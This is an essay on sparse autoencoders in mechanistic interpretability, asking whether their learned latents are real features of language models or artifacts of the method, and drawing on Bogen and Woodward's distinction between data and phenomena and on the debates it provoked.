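# Data, phenomena and instruments: do sparse-autoencoder features belong to the network or to the method?

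## Sparse autoencoders and the question about their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a combination of a few parts chosen from thousands or millions. People can often say what a part responds to, such as percent signs after numbers or adverbs of frequency like "often". SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs.

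The parts differ from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 parts on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared only about 30% of their parts. The rest may be real components of the network that one run found and the other missed, or they may be by-products of training an SAE. Deciding between these explanations requires a fairly exact account of what an SAE computes and what it means for two runs to share a part.

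### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

Researchers first tried to interpret neurons, the single units of a layer, one at a time. In language models this mostly failed, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. They then turned to directions, which need not line up with any neuron. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation points that way.

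Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered a reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties. A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with n. A network could therefore store many more properties than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, an arrangement called superposition. To see when it happens, they trained tiny networks to pass five input properties through two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

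Rarity matters because interference does harm only when properties occur together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of three properties represented by directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only one property is present, its direction has a positive dot product with the activation and the other two have negative ones, so discarding the negative values recovers the property exactly. If all three are present in equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no properties present.

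In such toy models, the experimenters put in the properties and know how many there are, but nobody knows how many a language model represents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that neurons that respond to several unrelated properties can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need.

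### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and a suitable search might recover the set. An SAE is one way to search. Write h for the activation. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a function σ that leaves most entries at zero. The result z is the code, a list of coefficients that are zero or positive. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient, then adds the results and one more offset to produce the reconstruction ĥ. The columns together make up the dictionary. A latent consists of one direction and the encoder weights that determine how strongly the latent fires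 on each token.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse enough, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. In the original design, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and R is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly, so no penalty is needed. In both designs, the directions usually have length one. Without this constraint, an SAE with an L1 penalty could lower its loss by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match, with no gain in sparsity.

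A small example shows the parts at work. Take the activation h = (2, 1) and a dictionary of the three directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and all offsets are zero. This gives 2, −0.13 and −1.87. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is z = (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is 2d₁ = (2, 0). The error is (0, 1), with squared length 1.

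With the same dictionary, another encoder could produce the code (2.58, 1.15, 0), which rebuilds h exactly, up to rounding. But this code uses two latents, and its coefficients add up to 3.73 instead of 2. Under an L1 penalty with weight α, the first code has a loss of 1 + 2α and the second has a loss of 3.73α, so the exact code has the lower loss only when α is below about 0.58. Whether d₂ counts as present in this activation therefore depends on α, which the experimenter picked.

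### Scores and labels

The usual score for a reconstruction is explained variance:

EV = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a score of 0.89 on one layer of GPT-2 for a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of which fire on each token.

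A high score is weak evidence about what matters to the network, because squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction. Yet replacing the activity along that direction with values from other inputs, at positions after the first token, barely changed the network's output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained partly on the network's output had two latents in the same cluster.

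The training loss includes no measure of meaning, so latents have to be labelled after training. The simplest method is to look at the text on which a latent fires most. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) does this for an SAE with 131,072 latents on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. It runs about 83.5 million tokens of mathematics text through the network and records the five different tokens to which each latent responds most strongly. This labelled 99% of the latents; the rest never fired. Because the labels came only from mathematics text, they may miss what a latent responds to in other text.

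In automatic explanation, a language model reads the strongest examples and writes a description. A second step tests the description. Paulo and Belrose, for example, scored each description by how well it distinguished 100 passages on which the latent fired from 100 on which it did not.

These scores can be high even when the network's weights or the SAE's dictionary are random. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the descriptions could still score highly. This is presumably because even a random network computes different activations for different words, so a latent that fires on one word gets an accurate description. In a control reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's dictionary at random directions and trained the rest. It scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. A good label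 is evidence that a latent fires on a describable kind of text, but it doesn't show whether the network does anything with that kind of text.

### When two latents match

Latents come in no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first matching their latents. The common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Many researchers count two latents as a match if their similarity is 0.7 or above, an angle of about 45° or less. Two random directions would almost never meet this threshold in a space of hundreds of dimensions, because they are almost always close to perpendicular.

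Some studies match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matches. The threshold for counting a match matters more, since a stricter one lowers the share of latents that recur in every type of SAE they tested.

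Two dictionaries can fail to match even when both can reconstruct the same points exactly. In the plane example, rotating the three directions by 60° puts each new direction 60° from its nearest old ones, a cosine of 0.5, so none match. Yet either dictionary can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two latents. The activations could still favour one dictionary. If they lie along the old directions, the old dictionary needs one latent for each activation and the new one needs two, so a sparsity penalty will be lower for the old dictionary.

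Latents matched by cosine similarity can still behave differently. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare cosine similarity with two other measures: whether two latents fire on the same inputs, and whether removing each one changes the network's output in the same way. They prove that cosine similarity and firing on the same inputs can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, each dictionary might have two latents with the same direction, one firing only on French text and the other only on English. The French latent of the first dictionary and the English latent of the second then have a cosine similarity of 1 but never fire together. Conversely, perpendicular latents can always fire together. A figure such as "30% shared" therefore depends on the measure and the cut-off. Paulo and Belrose used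 a stricter test than most, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the directions.

### What the experimenter chooses

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. Sizes range from a few thousand latents to tens of millions; one dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. As Shi and colleagues stress, neither number is a count of anything in Claude, because the size is a setting. Size also affects the latents themselves, since a broad latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, an effect called feature splitting.

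The seed fixes the random weights that training starts from. The architecture fixes σ and the penalty, and there are several designs besides ReLU and TopK. Researchers also choose the level of sparsity by setting α or k. For TopK, Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 active latents as the common range.

Finally, an SAE's features depend on its training text, which the experimenter runs through the network to produce activations for the SAE. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general text of the kind used to build language models mostly had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format did. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and count the dependence as a defect in a method that was supposed to find the basic units of a network's computation.

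### Latents, features and their possible owners

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever they are supposed to reveal, which makes it hard to ask whether the two coincide. More recent work separates them. Suvorikova and colleagues define a latent as a learned component of an SAE, and a feature as a property of the network's representations or behaviour that a latent may capture. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same distinction but defines a feature more strongly, as a "ground-truth concept the model operates on". The more cautious definition is better. Training an SAE always produces the chosen number of latents, but whether a given latent reveals a feature has to be investigated.

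Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present what an SAE finds as one valid approximate decomposition among several. This is sensible advice for writing up results, but it does not explain why a particular latent appeared. There are at least three possible explanations. The latent may track a property of the network, in which case a different method applied to the same activations should find that property too. It may instead reflect the method, in which case it changes with the penalty, the dictionary size or the random seed. Or it may reflect patterns in how words and topics occur in the text. An SAE could pick up these patterns from any network that represents different words differently, including one that has learned nothing.

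The answer may be mixed even for a single latent. If a latent fires on percent signs, its direction could come from the network, its narrowness from the dictionary's large size, and its presence in the dictionary from training text full of statistics.

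## Data and phenomena in Bogen and Woodward

Every measuring instrument affects its own output, so other sciences met this problem long before SAEs existed. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) gave philosophers of science terms for describing it. Data are the records that a measurement produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs and test scores. Phenomena are stable features of the world that researchers infer from data, such as the temperature at which a metal melts. The paper opposes the view, shared by the logical positivists and many of their critics, that scientific theories explain and predict what people observe. According to Bogen and Woodward, people mostly observe data, while theories explain phenomena.

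### The melting point of lead

Their first example comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who listed the fact that lead melts at 327 °C among laws about observable things. Bogen and Woodward answer that nobody observes this fact. One standard method is to put finely powdered lead in a thin capillary tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes colour. Each trial gives a slightly different number. Suppose that five trials give these readings, in degrees Celsius (the numbers are invented):

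327.1, 327.8, 327.4, 327.9, 327.3

The mean of the five readings is 327.5. The standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the chemist repeated the whole set of measurements, is the standard deviation of the readings (0.34) divided by the square root of five, or about 0.15. The chemist reports 327.5 ± 0.15. None of the readings equals 327.5, and a sixth need not either. The reported figure is an inference about lead from readings that also depend on the tube, the sensor and the chemist.

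Woodward later put the relation into a formula:

d_i = f(M, u_i)

Here d_i is one reading, M is the true melting point, and u_i is everything else that affected that reading, including impurities in the sample, the gap between the lead and the sensor, the sensor's starting temperature, and when the chemist noticed the colour change. M is the same in every trial, while u_i varies. To explain why the fourth reading was 327.9, the chemist would need to know all the causes in u_4 and the function f that combines them, and in practice nobody does.

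Estimating M requires much less. Suppose that each reading is M plus an error, and that each error is the sum of many small, independent effects of similar size, each as likely to raise the reading as to lower it. Then the readings form roughly a bell curve around M, and their mean is a good estimate of M because the errors largely cancel. These assumptions concern the errors as a group, so a chemist can have good grounds for them without knowing why any single reading was high.

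The worrying assumption is that errors go up as often as down. Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees high. The readings become 329.1, 329.8, 329.4, 329.9 and 329.3, with a mean of 329.5 and the same standard error as before. Each reading is now M + 2 plus a varying error, and averaging shrinks only the varying error, not the two-degree bias. With 500 readings of the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.015, a tenth of its earlier value, but the mean would still be about two degrees too high. To find the bias, the chemist needs a different kind of thermometer or a substance whose melting point is already known.

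Mesosomes are an example of this kind of shared bias. They looked like inward folds in the membranes of certain bacteria. As Schindler recounts in *Theory-laden experimentation*, researchers replicated the observation many times in the 1950s and 1960s and took mesosomes for real parts of the cell. In the mid-1970s, biologists concluded that the techniques used to preserve the specimens had produced them.

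Retraining an SAE with new seeds is like taking more readings with the same thermometer. A latent that appears under every seed is not an accident of the seed, but it could still come from something all the runs share, such as the sparsity penalty or the training text. Lead is an easier case in one respect, because chemists agree that it has a melting point, so every reading estimates the same number. Two dictionaries can't be averaged like those readings, since a latent in one may correspond to three in the other, or to none. We also can't assume that the network contains anything for the latents to estimate, since that is the question at issue.

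### Stable phenomena and idiosyncratic data

Bogen and Woodward draw a general contrast from cases like this. Data are idiosyncratic because they depend on many causes that come together only in a particular experimental arrangement, and they rarely occur outside it. A phenomenon results from a few causes that can operate in many settings, so it recurs. Lead melts whenever it gets hot enough, whether or not a thermometer is present. Researchers should therefore be able to detect the same phenomenon by different procedures, even if these yield quite different data.

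Bogen and Woodward think phenomena are part of the world, not of our way of describing it. James McAllister disputes this, arguing that investigators choose which patterns count as phenomena. For Bogen and Woodward, phenomena can be objects, events, processes or states. They disagree with Ian Hacking's view that physicists create most of their phenomena in the laboratory, and think this description fits data better.

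Bogen and Woodward's main case is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973. The weak force is the fundamental force that causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The dominant model of the 1960s allowed it to act only through charged particles. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam's newer theory predicted that it could also act through a neutral particle, the Z⁰, in interactions called neutral currents. Two groups looked for these interactions by firing neutrinos at matter. In the familiar interaction, the neutrino turns into a muon, a charged particle that detectors can register. In a neutral current, a neutrino comes out again and leaves no track, so the evidence for a neutral current was a burst of other particles with no muon.

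At CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, physicists used a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible trails. They took about 290,000 photographs, of which roughly 100 seemed to show neutral currents. At the National Accelerator Laboratory (NAL) in Illinois, a second group used electronic detectors, and in a crucial run it interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence of neutral currents. The photographs depended on the size of the chamber, the liquid in it and the timing of the cameras. The electronic records depended on different equipment with different faults, but both groups used their data as evidence for the same phenomenon.

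In a footnote, Bogen and Woodward turn this expectation into a test for artifacts. They say researchers should become suspicious if a supposed phenomenon appears in only one very specialised body of data, or if its characteristics "vary greatly depending upon the details of the detection-procedure employed". Many SAE latents disappear when the seed changes, which makes them suspect by this test.

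Failing this test justifies only suspicion, because a real phenomenon can fail it. *Data and Phenomena* (Woodward 1989) describes what happened next at NAL. The physicists worried that some muons were escaping at wide angles, which would make ordinary interactions look like neutral currents. To catch more of them, they moved the muon detector closer and replaced four feet of iron shielding with 13 inches of steel. The neutral currents seemed to disappear, and many in the group concluded that they did not exist. In fact, the result had changed because the new procedure was faulty: other particles were now passing through the thinner shield and registering as muons. Similarly, if a latent disappears when researchers switch to another SAE architecture, the new architecture may be worse at finding it.

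Woodward compares a phenomenon to a signal in noise. He also expects a real signal to become clearer as researchers improve their instruments and remove sources of error. The reported effects of parapsychology instead become weaker as the controls become stricter. But to apply this to the NAL episode, one has to know which version of the detector was better, and for some time the physicists thought the worse one was better.

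### What theories explain

Bogen and Woodward argue that theories seldom explain data, because data depend on so many local causes. They mean systematic explanation, which shows in detail how a fact depends on certain factors and covers many facts with few principles. Maxwell and Boltzmann, for instance, derived an approximate version of the gas laws from assumptions about how molecules move and interact. A theory of molecular structure could explain in the same way why lead melts near 327.5 °C, but not why a particular reading was 327.9 °C. Bogen and Woodward accept that phenomena explain data in a weaker sense, since neutral currents were among the causes of the photographs at CERN, but identifying one cause among many does not explain the data systematically.

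Some writers sympathetic to parapsychology complained that its critics explained the results piecemeal, by fraud in one experiment and unconscious cues in another, while parapsychologists could offer a single explanation for all of them. Bogen and Woodward reply that only phenomena, not data, call for a unified explanation. To reject the inference to telepathy, critics need only show that the experiments failed to rule out fraud, cues or chance, not which of these produced a given score. By the same reasoning, an SAE researcher can decline to treat a latent from a single run as a feature without working out why that run produced it.

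*Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that scientists do sometimes have to explain their data. One reason is to remove noise. Cooling a light detector reduces thermal noise but not shot noise, which arises because light arrives in separate photons. The remedy for shot noise is to collect more light, so an experimenter has to know which kind is present. Another reason is to justify discarding data. In 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron, wrote "Publish" beside his record of one oil drop. He then calculated an aberrant charge from it, wrote "Won't work", and never published the result or his reason for leaving it out. If researchers don't have to explain such omissions, they can discard whatever disagrees with their expectations.

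The encyclopedia also reports an objection from the philosopher Sabina Leonelli, who denies that data are confined to one experimental context. She argues that other researchers can reuse suitably prepared data for new purposes. This is a fair correction about how scientists use data, but it doesn't change the causal point. A photograph from CERN still depends on the workings of one chamber, whoever analyses it.

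### Grounds for trusting an inference

If researchers cannot explain most of their data, they need other grounds for trusting the data. Bogen and Woodward discuss several, beginning with the control of confounders, which are factors that produce data similar to those the phenomenon would produce. At CERN the main confounder was neutrons, which neutrinos from the beam knocked out of the surrounding equipment. A neutron leaves no track, so when one hit a nucleus in the chamber, the result looked like a neutral current.

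Nobody could calculate the number of neutrons from basic theory, so the physicists made several rough estimates, by simulation and other means. Together these suggested an upper limit too low to account for all the candidate events, which persuaded many of them but not all. They also expected neutrons to cause events mostly near the walls of the chamber, whereas the candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of it. Neither argument explained any individual photograph, or even ruled out a neutron as its cause. Sometimes researchers instead design the experiment to limit false signals. To detect neutrinos from the Sun, for example, they buried a tank of cleaning fluid a mile underground, where the rock blocked much of the radiation that could have produced the same signal.

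Replication is most useful when the second experiment differs from the first. Woodward gives the example of Samuel Ting, whose group at Brookhaven National Laboratory spent months collecting evidence of a new particle but delayed announcing it to rule out artifacts. When a group at another laboratory, SLAC, found the same particle with a different kind of accelerator, both groups announced it immediately. Failed replications matter too. After a team reported a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, critics noted that earlier searches should have found such particles but had not. A new analysis suggested that the team had probably detected a heavy nucleus breaking up.

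Calibration means testing the instrument on something already known. The solar neutrino experiment counted the argon atoms that neutrinos produced in the cleaning fluid, and the physicist Ray Davis had to make sure he was not losing any. He released a known number of argon atoms into the apparatus and recovered them with the expected efficiency. The closest equivalent for SAEs is to train one on a toy network whose properties the experimenters built in. Success there is encouraging, although a language model may differ from the toy network in ways that matter.

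Finally, researchers need statistical arguments about how much data to collect, how to combine it and when to discard some of it. Such arguments can justify choosing the messier experiment. Many theorists wanted to look for neutral currents in collisions between neutrinos and electrons, which had little background noise. These were so rare that both groups chose collisions with nuclei, which physicists understood less well but produced far more data.

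None of these methods requires a theory of how the instrument works. Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber in the early 1950s, was wrong about why the bubbles form, and physicists used the chamber successfully even though they had no correct explanation until 1958. Physicists can also show that an instrument is unreliable without a theory of how it works. In the 1920s, physicists in Vienna counted particles by having assistants watch a screen for faint flashes. James Chadwick, visiting from Cambridge, secretly alternated normal conditions with a set-up in which no particles could reach the screen, and the assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights is a control of the same kind, since such a network has learned nothing for them to detect.

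### The assumptions behind the inference

Woodward corrected parts of the account in a 2011 restatement. He conceded that people can observe some phenomena, so being unobservable is not part of what makes something a phenomenon. He also conceded that the original claims about what is typical of data and theories were too strong. But he insisted that the step from data to a phenomenon always needs substantive empirical assumptions, which are claims about the world that the data do not establish and that may be false. In the example of lead's melting point, one such assumption is that the errors have no common direction.

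One of his examples is the smoothing of brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. The measurements are noisy, so analysts often replace the value for each cube with an average over the cube and its neighbours. Suppose that a row of five cubes has the values 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. Averaging each value with its two neighbours gives 0, 3, 3, 3, 0. This is useful if the 9 was noise, but if a single cube really was active, smoothing has turned one strong response into three weak ones. Smoothing therefore helps only if real activity usually extends over several neighbouring cubes, and analysts who use it are assuming this about the brain.

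The sparsity penalty in an SAE relies on the same sort of assumption, that the network represents only a few properties at a time. The penalty will produce a sparse code even if this assumption is false, so a sparse code is not evidence for it.

Philosophers disagree about how far such assumptions may include the theory under test. Bogen and Woodward had argued that researchers can establish the reliability of data largely without the theory that explains the phenomenon, which would avoid the circularity of using a theory to justify the data that confirm it. Schindler (2011), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, objects that science does not work this way. He points to the striped pattern of magnetism on the ocean floor, which became important evidence for plate tectonics, and argues that researchers can ignore data that look irrelevant from their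 theoretical standpoint. In *How to Discern a Physical Effect from Background Noise* (2008), he argues that statistical and experimental methods were not enough to distinguish neutral currents from the background, and that physicists accepted the currents as real only with the support of the Weinberg–Salam theory.

The history gives this objection some force. The simulations did not persuade some of the CERN physicists, and the NAL group changed its mind twice. When that group first decided in favour of neutral currents, it knew that CERN was about to announce the same result. But it then decided against them, and so against the theory, because of results from its own altered detector. It returned to its first conclusion partly because of a more careful analysis of how particles pass through steel, a subject the Weinberg–Salam theory does not cover.

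Woodward can reply that the inference from data to phenomena was never supposed to be free of theory. It always rests on assumptions, some of them theoretical, and a theory may also give researchers a reason to run an experiment or to check it again. The original claim was only that researchers need not explain the data or assume the theory that the phenomenon is supposed to support. If Schindler is right about neutral currents, even this narrower claim fails in the case that Bogen and Woodward relied on most. It could still hold for many other experiments, but it would no longer be a claim about experiments in general.

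Schindler does not conclude that such reasoning is irrational. In *Theory-laden experimentation* he distinguishes between a theory that guides judgments about data and one that determines them. When physicists heard a report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, most suspected a mistake because the theory of relativity had so much independent support. Relativity gave them a reason to look for an error but did not guarantee that there was one. Schindler acknowledges the risk that researchers may stop looking for errors once a result agrees with the theory. Someone who expects a network to have a feature for refusing harmful requests runs the same risk when they find a latent with a suitable label.

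## Whether investigators choose which patterns count as phenomena

Schindler's objection concerns how researchers come to believe in a phenomenon, while James McAllister's concerns what makes something a phenomenon. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, McAllister (1997) accepts that theories explain phenomena rather than data, and that phenomena correspond to patterns in data. He argues that anyone who accepts this must give up the idea that phenomena exist independently of investigators. If he is right, investigators must decide what counts as a feature before anyone can say whether a latent reveals a feature of the network.

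### The argument from patterns

McAllister starts from Woodward's remark that detecting a phenomenon means finding a fairly stable and simple pattern in noisy data. He then points out that any data set contains any pattern, provided the remainder may be as large as necessary. For data E and any pattern A of the same length,

E = A + R_A

where R_A is whatever remains after subtracting A from E. McAllister calls this remainder noise, but he doesn't mean error. Perfectly accurate data would split up in the same way.

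The five invented readings for the melting point of lead (327.1, 327.8, 327.4, 327.9 and 327.3) can be described as a flat line at 327.5, with remainders of −0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. They can also be described as an alternation between 327.3 and 327.8, with remainders of −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The alternation fits better, but no chemist would report that lead melts half a degree hotter in every second trial. A third description is the list of readings itself, which leaves no remainder.

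Bogen and Woodward think the world contains relatively few phenomena, so they need to say how the patterns that correspond to phenomena differ from the rest. They can't say that good theories explain these patterns, because they have already characterised phenomena as what theories explain. McAllister argues that properties such as stability and simplicity don't help either. A stable pattern is one that also appears in a larger data set, but the larger data set contains every other pattern too, each with some remainder. Simplicity leaves infinitely many candidates, since adding a constant to a simple pattern produces another simple pattern. Someone also has to decide how simple a pattern must be to count.

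In McAllister's view, the only way to reduce the number of patterns is to add a limit on noise. A limit of zero leaves one pattern, the exact copy of the data, so theories would have to explain the data themselves. An investigator has to choose any other limit, because nothing in the data makes 5% a better choice than 10%. He concludes that investigators stipulate which patterns are phenomena, and that they usually pick the ones they want to study or explain.

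One of McAllister's examples is the orbit of Mars. Measurements of the planet's position contain circles, ellipses and more complicated curves, each with its own noise level. Kepler took planetary orbits to be ellipses. Newton described curves that depart slightly from ellipses because other bodies also pull on the planets, and these curves fit the data with less noise. McAllister sees no grounds for saying that one of them identified the real phenomenon and the other missed it. He thinks astronomers choose which aspect of the planet's motion to explain, but the motion itself doesn't depend on them.

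This example supports a weaker conclusion than McAllister's. Newton's theory explains both why the ellipse is nearly right and why Mars departs from it, so an astronomer can accept the ellipse and a more exact curve as descriptions of one motion at different levels of precision. The measurements can also be described as a square orbit plus an enormous remainder. For phenomena to be a matter of stipulation, the square must have as good a claim as the ellipse to be a phenomenon, and being able to describe the data this way doesn't establish that.

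### Interests and assumptions

McAllister says that one scientist may study the near-constancy of lead's melting point while another studies how it depends on air pressure or a magnetic field. He treats these as different choices of phenomenon. Woodward replies that investigators' interests explain why they work on one phenomenon rather than another, but don't determine which phenomena exist. Lead's melting point can be constant at a fixed pressure and also vary with pressure, whichever of these facts a scientist cares about. A chemist who stipulated that lead melts at a higher temperature in even-numbered trials would be wrong.

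Choosing the flat line requires an assumption, for instance that the melting point of an element depends only on which element it is. Woodward holds that such assumptions are true or false and that researchers can have evidence for them. McAllister (2009) replies in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* that this evidence must consist of patterns in earlier data, such as flat lines for other elements. The same question then arises about those patterns, so the assumption only moves the problem to the earlier data.

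The regress is real, but it isn't specific to claims about phenomena. If earlier evidence supports nothing until someone has justified it without any assumptions, then no empirical claim has any support.

McAllister is more successful against a narrower proposal of Woodward's, that a pattern corresponds to a phenomenon only if the noise around it is random. He tests this on measurements of microwave radiation from the sky. Cosmologists find a uniform glow in them at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which they trace to the separation of matter and radiation in the early universe. They also find that one side of the sky is warmer than the other by a few thousandths of a degree, because of the Earth's motion. Three fainter patterns, measured in hundred-thousandths of a degree, have other explanations, one of which is radio emission from the Milky Way. Subtracting any one of the five patterns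 leaves the other four, so the remainder is never random, and Woodward's proposal would disqualify all five. The example shows that one data set can contain evidence of several phenomena. But cosmologists found a physical explanation for each of these patterns, which they have not done for patterns chosen at random.

### Phenomena that are not patterns

The mistake may lie in the first premise, that phenomena correspond to patterns in data. Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion of a scientific phenomenon*, rejects this premise, citing the discovery of a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi. Mayor and Queloz measured the star's speed towards or away from the Earth and found that it rose and fell like a sine curve. The curve was a pattern in their data, but the phenomenon they detected was the planet, whose gravity was pulling the star back and forth.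 The curve alone was not strong evidence for theories about how planets form, because pulsations of the star or spots on its rotating surface could also have produced it. Other methods could have revealed the same planet through completely different patterns.

If Apel is right, the choice of noise limit matters much less, because it doesn't affect whether the planet exists. McAllister had already objected to using causes to sort patterns. He argued that phenomena contribute to every pattern and that no phenomenon produces a pattern by itself, so we would first need to know which phenomena exist. But the astronomers didn't need to know this, because they were comparing a few possible causes of one curve and could look for other effects that a planet, a pulsation or a spot would have.

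Apel defines phenomena as states of affairs that can support theories or call for explanation, and that scientists in a given context have good reason to accept. This brings him closer to McAllister, because whether something counts as a phenomenon then depends partly on what scientists know. On this definition, the planet was a hypothesis until there was enough evidence for it, and only then became a phenomenon, although it had existed before.

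Bruce Glymour (2000), in *Data and Phenomena: A Distinction Reconsidered*, argues that McAllister and his opponents are both wrong to think science needs the distinction between data and phenomena. As Apel reports the argument, statisticians already distinguish a sample from the population it comes from. The mean of five readings describes a sample, and the mean for lead in general describes a population, so calling one "data" and the other a "phenomenon" adds nothing. This seems about right for lead, but a planet is not a statistic of any population, and neither is a neutral current. The difference also matters for SAEs, because a pattern could hold across all of a network's activations, not only a sample of them, and still be caused by the text rather than the network.

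### Robust patterns and more than one description

Katherine Brading, in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, accepts McAllister's arithmetic but denies that much follows from it. She compares it with Newton's first law, which says that a body with no force acting on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. We could always pick any body, declare it free of forces, and invent forces to account for how everything else moves. The law still isn't empty, because some way of choosing makes all the remaining forces follow simple laws, and there might have been no such choice.

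Likewise, Brading argues, every pattern is compatible with the data, but only some are robust, meaning that researchers find them again when they repeat the procedure or use a different one. She takes robustness as evidence that the world restricts which patterns can count as phenomena. She suspects that if McAllister won't accept even this, his challenge is just general scepticism.

Brading doesn't think robustness leads to a single correct description of the world, because different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests. Physicists, for example, use largely independent theories for different ranges of energy, and she sees no good reason in current physics to assume that a final theory underlies them all. A realist can therefore accept several descriptions without accepting every possible one, and this part of McAllister's conclusion seems worth keeping.

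Robust patterns can still mislead investigators about their cause. *What's the Signal?*, a conference paper on how philosophers use the terms "signal" and "noise", discusses perytons, patterns in radio telescope data that resembled bursts from distant galaxies. Perytons were stronger and more stable than the patterns that the real bursts produced, but they came from a microwave oven in the building. They disappeared when researchers banned its use during telescope hours.

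### Dennett's tests and McAllister's reply

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed a way to distinguish real patterns from bogus ones. He wanted to know in what sense beliefs are real, and started with a simpler case of six pictures, each made of 900 dots. The same program had made them all by printing alternating black and white bars and adding different amounts of noise. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are mostly intact, sending the rule "ten black, then ten white" and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Specifying one position out of 900 takes 10 bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots would need about 90 bits, plus a few for the rule. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, which the bars did not in the noisiest picture.

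Dennett requires a general system that could describe any 900-dot picture. This rules out shortening the message by naming one picture "F" and transmitting only that letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so a name would need up to 900 bits, which saves nothing over sending the picture dot by dot.

Dennett's other test is prediction. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for fewer. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real. He therefore agrees with McAllister that people can reasonably tolerate different amounts of noise, although not every pattern would let a bettor make money.

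James Ladyman and Don Ross later tightened these tests by adding, roughly, that a pattern is not real if a more economical one supports the same predictions. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects both versions. He requires that a test of reality neither presuppose what the world contains nor depend on anyone's choices, and he argues that Ladyman and Ross's test does both. It appeals to devices that current physics allows, and its extra condition leaves at most one real pattern in each data set, a restriction for which he sees only a pragmatic reason.

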